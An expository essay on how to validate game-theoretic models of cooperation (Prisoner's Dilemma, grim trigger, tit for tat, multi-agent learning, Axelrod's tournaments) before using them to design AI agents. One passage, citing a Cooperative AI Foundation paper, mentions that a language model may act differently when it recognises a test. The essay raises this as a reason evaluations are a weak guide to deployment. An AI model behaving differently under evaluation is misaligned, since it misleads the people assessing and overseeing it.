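# Standards for validating formal models of cooperation among AI agents

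## How a model of cooperation leads to a design recommendation

A formal model of cooperation is a mathematical or computational description of agents, the choices open to them and the payoffs those choices bring. Researchers use it to derive how much the agents will cooperate. Economists, biologists and political scientists built most of these models to understand people, firms, states and animals. Some researchers now also use them to advise on how to build an AI agent that will deal with other agents, or what rules a platform should set for the agents that meet on it. Such advice is a design recommendation, and its target system is the real agents and setting it concerns.

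A design recommendation can only be as good as the match between the model and the target system. Even the simplest and best-known model in the field shows where that match could fail.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game that became the Prisoner's Dilemma at the Rand Corporation in early 1950, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners deciding whether to confess. A more useful story here involves two AI agents, run by different companies, that have agreed to swap data. Each can cooperate by sending clean data that cost money to prepare, or defect by sending junk. Each chooses before it sees what the other has sent. The table lists the agent's own payoff first and that of its co-player (the other agent) second.

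| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the common ones in this literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so two agents that each pursue their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

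Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose that after each round the two agents meet again with probability d, the continuation probability, so that neither ever knows that a round is the last. A match then lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, which is two rounds if d is 0.5 and ten if d is 0.9. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that fixes the agent's next action for everything it might have seen so far. Four strategies recur throughout the literature. Two of them, always cooperating and always defecting, ignore the co-player's moves. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects, and then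 defects for the rest of the match.

Take two grim-trigger agents. If both stick to their rule, each earns 3 in every round. Later rounds count for less because the match may end before them, so the expected total is

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Now let one of them defect. It earns 5 in that round. The co-player defects ever after, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, which brings 1 per round. The expected total is

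5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the agents' prospects are the same in every round they reach. At d = 0.4, an agent expects about 5.7 from defecting and 5 from continuing to cooperate. At d = 0.9, it expects 14 from defecting and 30 from continuing to cooperate.

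The threshold for grim trigger does not hold for every rule that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Against tit for tat, an agent can defect, cooperate during the one round of punishment, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The discounted total is 5/(1 − d²), which is more than steady cooperation earns unless d is at least 2/3. At d = 0.6, two grim-trigger agents are therefore in equilibrium, but two tit-for-tat agents are not. A designer who concludes from the grim-trigger calculation that agents should reciprocate, and then installs tit for tat, is using a rule that the calculation does not cover.

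The uncertain ending also matters. If both agents know that the match lasts exactly ten rounds, they defect in round ten because their choices can't affect any later round. Since they will defect in round ten regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the last round is known, mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium consistent with this reasoning.

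### Populations, simulations and language models

Equilibrium analysis checks whether either of two agents would gain by switching from its current strategy. It doesn't explain how the agents came to use those strategies. Evolutionary models address that by starting with a whole population that uses a mix of strategies and letting those with higher payoffs become more common. Strategies can spread without biological reproduction, for example if operators copy the software of agents that do well.

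The standard rule for this is the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state it for a population whose members meet at random. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that follows strategy i, fᵢ for the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ for the average payoff of everyone. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff, so it shrinks when the strategy earns less than the average.

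In a population where some agents play tit for tat and the rest always defect, two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each over a match when d = 0.9. When tit for tat meets a defector, it loses the first round and then defects back, so it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. If tit-for-tat agents make up a share x of the population, they average 9 + 21x and the defectors average 10 + 4x. The two averages are equal when x is 1/17, about 6%. Above that share, tit for tat spreads until it has taken over, and below that share it dies out. With d = 0.6, the tipping point is 50%.

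Hofbauer and Sigmund call this pattern bistability, meaning that both pure populations are stable and the starting mixture determines which one results. They also prove that in some games, including versions of rock-scissors-paper, the population never settles at the Nash equilibrium.

Equations like these get unwieldy once agents differ in many ways, make mistakes or meet only their neighbours. Researchers then turn to agent-based simulation, in which a program represents each agent separately, plays out the encounters and records the results. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit for tat famous, names deduction and simulation as the field's two principal methods in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000). In a teaching exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society, for example, students start with tit-for-tat agents as 10% of a population, vary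 the number of interactions and the size of the payoffs, and look for the conditions under which reciprocity spreads. They then add a probability that an agent defects by mistake when it intends to cooperate.

When two tit-for-tat agents play a long match in which either can make mistakes, one mistake sets off a chain of retaliation that only another mistake can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that with any error rate above zero and below one half, their average payoff per round approaches that of two agents choosing at random. With the payoffs above, that average is (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 without errors. Two grim-trigger agents do even worse, because they rarely cooperate again after the first mistake.

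The agents in all these models are decision rules that somebody wrote down. A language-model agent's choices instead come from a large language model trained on text and then adjusted to be helpful, so its developer cannot look up the rule it follows in the data-swapping game. The agent may behave like tit for tat when the task is described one way and follow a different pattern when it is described another way.

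### What the recommendation takes for granted

Someone who has worked through this material might well tell the operator of a data-swapping platform to make interactions last long enough and to deploy agents that reciprocate. The advice has two parts. One changes the mechanism, meaning the rule of interaction (here repetition) that alters what agents choose, and the other changes the agents. It sounds like a conclusion of the mathematics, but the mathematics contains no platform. To get from the threshold of 0.5 to the advice, one has to assume that

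1. the game in the model is the game the agents are really in;
2. the agents behave as the model has them behave;
3. of the several equilibria the model allows, the agents reach the cooperative one;
4. the cooperative outcome is the one the designer wants.

Whether the game is right depends mostly on matters of fact, namely what the payoffs are, how often the agents meet again, and whether each can tell clean data from junk when the data arrive. Small errors about these facts can reverse the advice. If junk data turn out to have some use, so that mutual defection is worth 2 instead of 1, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 1/2 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3, and a platform with d = 0.6 no longer meets it.

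These quantities are often hard to measure. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) lists the discount factor, the probability that an interaction will continue, and the information agents have about each other's choices among the things researchers struggle to observe outside the laboratory. A platform that logs every exchange can probably estimate at least the continuation probability better than an economist studying firms can, but it can't learn from those logs what a clean dataset was worth to the company that received it.

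How the agents behave is also a matter of fact, and how hard it is to establish depends on the agent. If the designer writes grim trigger in a few lines of code, reading and testing the code will establish most of it. For a language-model agent, the designer has to watch what it does, and watching it in a toy game may not be enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that such experiments are a weak guide to behaviour in deployment. The games are very simple, their framing affects how the models behave, the classic dilemmas probably occur in the training data, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. The paper adds that an agent can look cooperative simply because it is too weak at pursuing goals to exploit anyone. The designer also usually controls only one of the agents, and the co-player may come from another company and follow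 a rule nobody on the platform has seen.

The assumption about equilibria is the easiest one to miss in the phrase "cooperation is an equilibrium." Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of d, including 0.99. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that if the future matters enough, there are equilibria with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to all of it. Cooperation between grim-trigger agents therefore becomes possible at the threshold of 0.5, but it is not guaranteed. Dal Bó and Fréchette draw the same distinction from laboratory data on people, concluding that most subjects may not cooperate even when an equilibrium can support cooperation.

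*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) questions whether equilibria can do much to predict or prescribe behaviour in complex repeated games, because the space of strategies is too large for any player to survey. Even three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma give an agent 21 possible situations in which to choose, and so about two million deterministic strategies. The paper accepts that equilibria are more informative when the underlying game is simple and repeated many times, which supports their use in this example more than in a realistic marketplace. Data can settle which equilibrium a given population reaches, and the evolutionary calculation indicates what to measure: the share of reciprocating agents at the start.

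Data cannot settle what the designer ought to want. In the model, "cooperate" is only a label for one of two moves, and the payoffs cover only the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that price setting by two rival firms is often treated as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation there means that both firms keep prices high, so their customers pay more. A designer who follows the same advice for two pricing agents gets the cooperation the model describes, but may regret the result. Evidence can show who gains and who loses from an outcome, but the designer must openly judge how to weigh those gains and losses.

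### Verification, calibration, validation and fit

Suppose the platform's designer builds an agent-based simulation before acting on the advice. Verification is checking that the code does what its author says it does. According to the algebra, two grim-trigger agents that make no mistakes should average 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 points per match when d = 0.75, so a program that reports 14 has a bug. A simulation can pass every such check and still not match any real platform.

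Calibration means setting the model's free parameters so that it matches known data. If a quarter of all exchanges in the logs were the last between the two agents involved, the designer sets d to 0.75. The designer might estimate the rate of accidental defections from records of failed uploads. Some of the numbers will be guesses, and it helps to know which ones the recommendation is sensitive to.

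Validation means checking, usually against data, that the model is good enough for its stated purpose. The designer might run the simulation and find that both sides send clean data in 90% of exchanges by the third month, then wait three months and count the real exchanges. If the true figure is 60%, the model is off by 30 percentage points on that measure. Empirical fit is how closely a model's output matches observed behaviour on a particular measure. A model could match the overall rate of clean exchanges and still be quite wrong about which agents defect, or when.

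A model's fit to the data used to calibrate it is weak evidence for the model, since its parameters could be adjusted to match those data. A measure of fit also does not validate a model by itself, because the acceptable error depends on what the designer needs to decide. An error of 30 percentage points may not matter to a designer who only wants to know whether longer contracts help, provided the model gets the direction right, but it may be a serious problem for one who has promised customers a 90% success rate.

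A model validated for one purpose may not be valid for another. *Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), a paper on simulations of social phenomena, states the general rule that a model used for a new purpose needs a new justification, and probably new checking and validation, even if its code has not changed. Reciprocity models were developed to explain why people or animals cooperate, so the rule applies when someone uses them to prescribe how an AI agent should behave.

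## When a model that prescribes is judged differently from one that explains

Researchers use an explanatory model to say why behaviour occurs, a predictive model to anticipate behaviour they don't yet know, and a prescriptive model to say how agents should behave or how someone should build them. The same equations can be used for all three purposes. An economist might use the grim-trigger calculation to explain why two firms keep their bargain, and an engineer might use it to decide what to install in a data-swapping agent. If the firms break their bargain, that counts against the economist's explanation, but less obviously against the engineer's recommendation, because the engineer's agents will do whatever the engineer programs them to do.

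The paper on social simulations that supplied the rule about new purposes distinguishes seven purposes, each with its own checks. A predictive model must anticipate data the modeller doesn't know. An explanatory model must produce known data through mechanisms that plausibly exist in the target system. A descriptive model needs good documentation of how it relates to evidence about a particular case. A model for theoretical exposition (working out what a set of assumptions implies) needs checked code and tests across many parameter settings, and it supports no claim about the observed world. The other purposes are illustration (making an idea clear with an example), analogy (thinking about something informally through a model) and social learning (building a model as a group to reach a shared understanding).

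Prescription isn't one of the paper's seven modelling purposes, although the paper allows that there are others. It classifies Axelrod's book on his computer tournaments as analogy because the book doesn't tie the simulation to particular measurements. On that reading, the best-known case for reciprocity began as a way of thinking about cooperation. A designer who relies on it needs a separate justification, and the paper's descriptions of the seven purposes don't specify what kind.

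### Five agendas and their tests

Shoham and colleagues write about multi-agent learning, in which an agent adapts while the agents around it may be adapting too. They complain that researchers had been defining learning rules more or less at will and then checking whether the rules settle into an equilibrium, without saying what problem this solved. They distinguish five research agendas, each of which implies its own test of success.

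| Agenda | Question | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule serve to calculate a property of a game, such as an equilibrium? | It finds the right answer at an acceptable cost |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn among other learners? | It agrees with their observed behaviour |
| "Normative" | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | No agent gains by changing its rule alone |
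| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents with a shared payoff learn to control a system together? | The joint payoff is high, and the agents need little computation, communication and time |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent act to earn a high reward among others? | It earns a high reward against a well-motivated class of co-players |

Fit to observed behaviour is the whole test only in the descriptive agenda. It is also part of the test in the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda, because Shoham and colleagues want a reason to think that the chosen co-players are the ones that matter.

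Their "normative" claims, so called "for lack of a better term", concern only which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. This use of the word is unusual, since a normative claim is ordinarily about what someone ought to do. Two agents that always defect pass the equilibrium test in the data-swapping game, but hardly any designer would want them.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several replies alongside the paper. In one of them, *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) see little use in the "normative" agenda. Economists want to know whether learners will come to play an equilibrium, and a theory that starts the learners in equilibrium assumes the answer. This is a good objection when strangers meet in a market, but it has less force when a designer installs all the agents and can choose where they start.

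Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, accept the five agendas but doubt that useful work fits within just one. They place the core of the field where three agendas overlap, in computing the properties of systems of real agents that have limited computing power and mostly pursue their own payoffs. On this view, a prescription must rest on a description of real agents. Fudenberg and Levine suggest a link in the other direction. Because learning rules for games have evolved over a long time, rules that are good to follow may also describe what people do. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because their bad rules have had much less time to die out.

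### What a prescribed rule has to achieve

Shoham and colleagues use two small games to show why equilibrium is a poor test of a prescription. They call the first a Stackelberg game. The row agent's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row plays Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the column agent does, the row agent earns one point more from Down than from Up. Up is therefore a dominated action, and the row agent has no reason to play it in a single round. If the row agent plays Down repeatedly, an attentive column agent replies with Left, and the row agent earns 2 and the column agent 1. If the row agent keeps playing Up instead, the column agent's best reply is Right, and they earn 3 and 2 respectively. By repeatedly playing a dominated action, the row agent teaches the column agent to play Right, which benefits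 both.

The row agent loses points while it teaches, and how many depends on how the column agent learns. Suppose the column agent uses fictitious play, which means it treats the frequencies of the row agent's past moves as fixed probabilities and plays the best reply to them. If the share of Up so far is p, Left earns the column agent 1 − p on average and Right earns 2p, so it switches to Right once p exceeds 1/3. After 20 rounds of Down, that takes 11 rounds of Up (if it stays with Left in a tie). The row agent loses a point in each of those rounds and gains a point in each later one, so it breaks even 22 rounds after it starts teaching and ends up worse off if the match stops sooner.

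The row agent can also do better than 3. If it plays Up in just over a third of rounds, the column agent keeps choosing Right, and the row agent averages about 3.67. The column agent gets about 0.67, less than the 1 it earned before being taught. A designer who wants cooperation therefore can't assume that the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda, which seeks high reward for one's own agent, will produce it.

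Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, points out that teaching assumes a co-player who learns. Against a column agent that always plays Left, the row agent loses a point per round for as long as it keeps trying to teach. Two teachers can also interfere with each other, as in Stone's example of two "bully" agents playing Chicken, a game in which each side can dare or yield and both do worst if both dare.

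The other game is rock-paper-scissors. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each throw at random with equal probability. A player who does this wins, draws and loses equally often on average against anybody, which averages zero if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, so the player can't be exploited but can't exploit a weak opponent either. Against someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always throwing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Shoham and colleagues report that equilibrium players never win the international tournaments. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto, which drew 495 entrants, said that he read his competitors' minds.

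Fudenberg and Levine would judge by whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium, not by the winner. They have a point, since someone would have won even if all 495 players had thrown at random, and that person might also have credited mind-reading. To show that the field was out of equilibrium, one would need a strategy that does better than average against it in expectation, which is also what an entrant looking for advice needs. Both describing the tournament and winning it therefore require finding out what the other players throw.

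If equilibrium is the wrong test, a designer might instead require a rule to have no regret. An agent has no regret if, over a long match, no single action played throughout would have earned it a higher average against the moves its co-player made. This standard treats the co-player's moves as fixed, even when they depend on the agent's own. For example, an agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat co-player for 100 rounds of the data-swapping game earns 300. It has a large regret, because defecting against the co-player's 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. But if it had actually defected throughout, tit for tat would have defected from the second round on, and the agent would have earned 5 + 99 = 104.

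Powers and Shoham make this objection in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* and propose three criteria instead. Each sets a target for the agent's average payoff. The agent may fall short of the target by a small margin ε, but it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of rounds it needs may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink or the game gets larger.

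- **Targeted optimality.** Against any co-player from a stated target class, the agent earns at least as much as the best response to that co-player would, minus ε.
- **Safety.** Against any co-player whatever, it earns at least its security value minus ε. The security value is the most an agent can guarantee itself regardless of what the other does.
- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, it earns at least its lowest payoff among the undominated Nash equilibria, minus ε. An equilibrium is undominated if no other equilibrium gives some player more and no player less.

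The target class is needed because no learner can do nearly as well as possible against every opponent. For example, a learner does best by cooperating with a grim-trigger agent when the future is long, but by defecting against an agent that always cooperates. It can tell the two apart only by defecting once, after which the grim-trigger agent never cooperates again.

What the criteria guarantee then depends on which class of co-players the designer picks. Powers and Shoham prove that their algorithm meets the criteria for stationary co-players, which draw their moves from the same probabilities in every round regardless of what happened before. In the data-swapping game, an agent that always defects also meets them. Defection is the best response to every stationary co-player and guarantees the security value of 1. It also satisfies the compatibility criterion if that criterion is applied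 to the equilibria of a single round, because mutual defection is the only one. The co-players that make cooperation worthwhile, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, aren't stationary, so the proof doesn't cover targeted optimality against them. Powers and Shoham regard such guarantees as a baseline and also test their algorithm against others in a tournament.

### The argument from designer control

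None of this yet answers the engineer who sees no need to compare a prescriptive model with behaviour at all. The engineer's argument is as follows.

1. An explanatory model has to fit behaviour because it makes claims about what agents do.
2. A prescriptive model makes claims about what agents should do, so an agent that does something else hasn't refuted it.
3. The designer decides what the agents do.
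4. The agents will therefore behave as they do in the model.
5. So the designer can act on the model without checking it against behaviour.

Shoham and colleagues come close to this when they write that agents controlling a system together have "no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm". They use the point only to set equilibrium analysis aside, which is a much narrower conclusion.

A design recommendation nearly always includes a forecast, so it can be judged by its results, even though agents departing from a prescription doesn't refute the prescription. Someone who advises a platform to install reciprocating agents is also predicting that clean data will follow, and if junk follows instead, the advice was bad. Even if the agents behave as prescribed, the result also depends on payoffs, information, errors and often other people's agents, and the designer's authority over its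 own agents doesn't extend to those.

Decision theory raises a similar problem for philosophers, because its models describe perfectly consistent choosers but are supposed to guide people who are not. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many supposed norms of rationality are idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience, much as physicists treat fluids as incompressible. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, distinguish the normative idealisations in such models, which pick out something the agent has reason to live up to anyway, from the descriptive idealisations, which are false factual statements that keep the model tractable.

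Beck and Jahn's main example is expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk. It assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and many theorists defend this as a requirement of rationality. It also assumes that for any such A, B and C there is some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. This second assumption is made for the mathematics, and Beck and Jahn see no independent reason why anyone's preferences ought to be that fine-grained.

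The assumptions in the grim-trigger calculation can be sorted the same way. "Agents never defect by accident" and "both agents know the payoffs" are factual simplifications. "An agent should keep cooperating with a co-player that cooperates" is a norm, if the designer endorses it. Designers can build their own agents to follow that norm, but declaring the model prescriptive doesn't make uploads reliable. Designer control therefore excuses only the assumptions that the designer can make true.

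Beck and Jahn also ask how a model with false assumptions can have the authority to guide anyone. Its authority might come from its assumptions, as an argument's force comes from its premises, but then the false assumptions are a problem. They tentatively prefer another account, on which a model captures the pattern in verdicts that people already have good reason to accept and extends it to cases where they have no such verdict. If they are right, a prescriptive model can be tested against people's considered judgments. Grim trigger would probably do badly on this test, because few platform operators would accept that one failed upload should end a partnership for good.

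Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, treats a normative model as any idealised representation used for a normative purpose. Its users need a key, like a map's, to tell which results apply to the world and which are artefacts of the mathematics. Roussos accepts that this makes inferences about what agents ought to do less direct and restricts each model to a limited purpose and scope. Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, likewise counts a domain of applicability among the elements of any model. Both philosophers write mainly about how individuals should reason and choose, so applying their accounts to machines is an extension. The extension seems safe, because whether a given platform lies inside a model's domain is a factual question, whoever controls the agents.

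### One designer controls every agent

The argument from designer control is strongest when one company runs every agent on the data-swapping platform and writes their decision rules in ordinary code. The company can then verify the code instead of collecting behavioural data. It doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the agents will reach, or even whether the chosen rules are in equilibrium, because no agent will look for a better rule.

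The game must still match the facts, including the error rate, and the shared payoff must stand for something the designer wants. Two tit-for-tat agents average 3 points per round without errors. Suppose that uploads sometimes fail, so that the co-player sees a defection where the agent meant to cooperate, but an intended defection never comes out as cooperation. One failure starts alternating retaliation, and a second can leave both agents defecting at once, after which they never cooperate again. Over a long match their average falls towards 1, below the 2.25 they get when errors run equally in both directions. A designer who left failed uploads out of the model would expect three times what the agents end up earning, even though every agent followed its code exactly.

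Designers may not often be able to choose every agent's algorithm. Tuyls and Parsons associate the assumption that they can with the early days of the field. They think that agents typically cooperate with some of their peers, compete with others, and change partners as their goals and resources change. The more modern task is mechanism design, where the designer sets the rules of interaction and has to get good results from whatever algorithms the agents use.

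Robot soccer, Stone's own research area, is a mixed case because one designer can write the whole team but not its opponents. Each simulated player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes a decision ten times a second with incomplete information. Stone adds that the match could be formally described as a game, but that this wouldn't help solve it, because current methods can't find equilibria at that scale. Even a designer with full control of a team may therefore have no solved model on which to base a prescription.

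### The agent meets agents built by others

When a model prescribes a rule for an agent, the designer controls only that agent's side of the interaction, so the value of the recommendation depends on how the other side responds. Suppose d is 0.9 and every co-player on the platform is either a grim-trigger agent or an agent that always cooperates. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 against both. An agent that always defects earns 14 against grim trigger and 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 against the unconditional cooperators. Cooperating is the better of these two rules only if more than 5/9 of the co-players are grim-trigger agents. As long as everyone cooperates, the platform's logs look the same whatever that share is. The designer has to know what co-players do after a defection, which the overall rate of clean exchanges doesn't reveal.

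The same co-players may respond differently under different matching rules. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, describe an experiment by Danieli in which people played 300 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four. In fixed pairs, they cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds. When the experimenter reshuffled the pairs after every round, they cooperated 15% of the time. A reciprocating agent that suits the fixed pairs would meet little cooperation in the shuffled groups.

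Fudenberg and Levine give the theoretical reason. In a large population with anonymous random matching, an agent gains almost nothing by influencing its current co-player's future moves, because the two are unlikely to meet again soon. Playing for the present round is then close to optimal unless the agent cares a lot about the distant future, so the Stackelberg lesson about teaching applies mainly to lasting pairs.

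Equilibrium is not always the best choice for a designer who needs a model of the co-players. Erev and Roth compare an equilibrium prediction with a simple learning model, which favours actions that have recently paid well, on ten randomly chosen constant-sum games played by people. One would have to watch about 17 pairs play a game before their average predicted a new pair better than the learning model did, but barely more than one pair to do better than equilibrium. In a constant-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about, and the learning model's success there doesn't make it a sound basis for advice about every dilemma. Erev and Roth acknowledge that simple learning models wrongly predict falling cooperation between players who stay in fixed pairs.

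A designer who sets the rules still needs to know how the players behave. People often cite the US Federal Communications Commission's spectrum auctions, on which academics advised, as a triumph of game theory. Stone thinks they can also be seen as a failure, because the theory's simplifications repeatedly led to auction rules that bidders could exploit. On the data-swapping platform, raising d from 0.4 to 0.9 makes cooperation possible between agents that respond to incentives, but it doesn't change the behavior of an agent that always defects.

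In this case, the assumptions that must match the facts are therefore those about the game, the matching pattern and the co-players' decision rules, including how they react to the new agent. The safety guarantee is the only promise a designer can make without data on co-players. In the data-swapping game, it is 1 point per round, the payoff from mutual defection.

### The agent is trained and may not carry out the prescription

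So far we have assumed that the designer's own agent follows the rule it is given. Training weakens this assumption, because the designer chooses the rewards or examples and the decision rule results from the training. "Reciprocate" then describes what the designer hopes the agent will do, and whether it does so is an empirical question.

Q-learning, a common training method, shows how a trained agent's rule can differ from the one its designer intended. The agent estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and updates these estimates from the rewards it receives. The proof that this leads to the best policy assumes an environment that doesn't adapt to the agent. Shoham and colleagues note that one can still use the method among other agents by treating the environment as passive, but that this can fail when a co-player changes its behaviour in response to past play. Attempts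 to adapt Q-learning to several agents have gone well in games of pure conflict and games with a shared payoff, but less well in general-sum games, the broad class that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stone is more hopeful, and expects single-agent methods to be a useful first attempt in some settings. On either view, designers can't infer the trained agent's rule from their own intentions. The inference is even harder with a language-model agent, because its behaviour may change with the wording of the task.

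Small departures from the prescription can be expensive. Take a trained agent that is supposed to play grim trigger but defects by accident in 5% of rounds while its relationship with a flawless grim-trigger co-player is intact. After the first slip both defect for the rest of the match. Let V be the trained agent's expected total at d = 0.9. Then

V = 0.95(3 + 0.9V) + 0.05(5 + 9),

which gives V ≈ 24.5, compared with 30 for an agent that never slips. The co-player did nothing wrong and does worse, with about 22.8. The slips also make cooperation less attractive to the co-player in the first place. The continuation probability at which it would rather cooperate than defect rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, so a platform with d = 0.52 would pass the original test and fail in practice.

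If the trained agent departs from the prescription, its designer can keep the model and retrain the agent. The economist can't retrain the misbehaving firms, so the prescriptive model is in a different position in that respect. But until the retraining works, forecasts derived from the model don't apply to the running agent, and the designer has to measure how often and when it departs from the rule. Random slips do roughly as much harm as the calculation indicates, but slips that follow a particular wording of the task could do much more, because another company might discover the wording and use it.

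## What proofs and simulated tournaments can support

Before anyone collects data, the case for a recommendation usually rests on a proof, a simulation or both. A proof establishes that its conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do. The grim-trigger threshold, for example, covers every continuation probability. A simulation establishes only what happens in the settings tested. If chance is involved, repeated runs make the result more precise but don't extend it to other settings.

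A small tournament shows the difference. Three strategies each play ten rounds of the data-swapping game against every entrant, including a copy of themselves.

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 |

Always defect finishes five points ahead of tit for tat, however long the matches are. Over n rounds, always defect totals 5n + n + (n + 4) = 7n + 4, and tit for tat totals 3n + (n − 1) + 3n = 7n − 1. This algebra covers every match length, while a simulation would have to test them one at a time.

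That proof still depends on having these three entrants. If grim trigger replaces always cooperate, always defect scores 14 + 10 + 14 = 38 in ten-round matches, while grim trigger and tit for tat score 30 + 9 + 30 = 69 each. If grim trigger instead joins the original three, always defect falls from first place to last with 88 points, while always cooperate scores 90 and the other two score 99 each.

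Changing the payoffs can also change which strategy wins. If mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points instead of 3, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but tit for tat wins the original tournament by 89 to 74.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that would play it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, reports that he repeated the round robin five times to make the scores more reliable. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the entry with the most points across all its matches won. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points per match. The runner-up averaged 500, and two agents that always cooperate with each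 other would get 600 each.

Axelrod published the results and called for new entries, this time also from readers of computer hobbyist magazines. The second tournament had 63 strategies and used five match lengths that the players didn't know. Tit for tat won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the five properties to which Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success: it is nice (never the first to defect), provocable, forgiving, simple, and not envious (it doesn't try to outscore its co-player). These properties became advice for anyone facing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

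Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, question how widely that advice applies (Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol). They point out that tit for tat can never outscore its co-player in a match, so it comes last if the first tournament's entries are ranked by matches won. This objection is weak for a company swapping data, since it gains nothing from its partner's loss and should care about total points.

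In their other, more troubling re-analysis, they divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. They used the original scores to work out the result for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11% of the time, while the entries listed in the score table as T&C and S&R won 30% and 25%.

Their edge over tit for tat probably came from knowing when the match would end, which entrants in the second tournament did not know. In the score table, each earned 600 points from its match with tit for tat, which earned 595. Those are exactly the scores that result if the other program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two (198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 and 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595). The eight entries that Axelrod classed as nice together won 99.7% of the re-run tournaments, so the re-analysis weakens the case for tit for tat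 much more than the case for being nice.

Knight and colleagues repeated Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times. Its final code has not survived, but the entrants' Fortran programs were still online, and the researchers got them running. Axelrod's article lists only four of the five match lengths, so they inferred the fifth from the reported average. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repetitions and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner.

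Borufsen's program mostly behaves like tit for tat, but it can escape cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its co-player seems to play randomly or mostly defect. If it had won, Axelrod would presumably still have recommended reciprocity, but perhaps not simplicity.

Tit for tat's second victory was also less independent of its first than it looks. Entrants had read the earlier results, and many wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. The strategies cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and a reciprocating strategy does well under those conditions.

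### Arnold's critique

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold thinks the whole research design was wrong. In *How Models Fail* (2015), he objects that Axelrod drew general lessons from "contingent simulation results", results that depend on the particular entrants, payoffs and rules. He allows one exception, Axelrod's theorem that tit for tat is collectively stable, which was proved and has lasted. A strategy is collectively stable if no newcomer can earn more against it than it earns against itself. With the payoffs used here, tit for tat meets that condition when the continuation probability is at least 2/3, as derived earlier.

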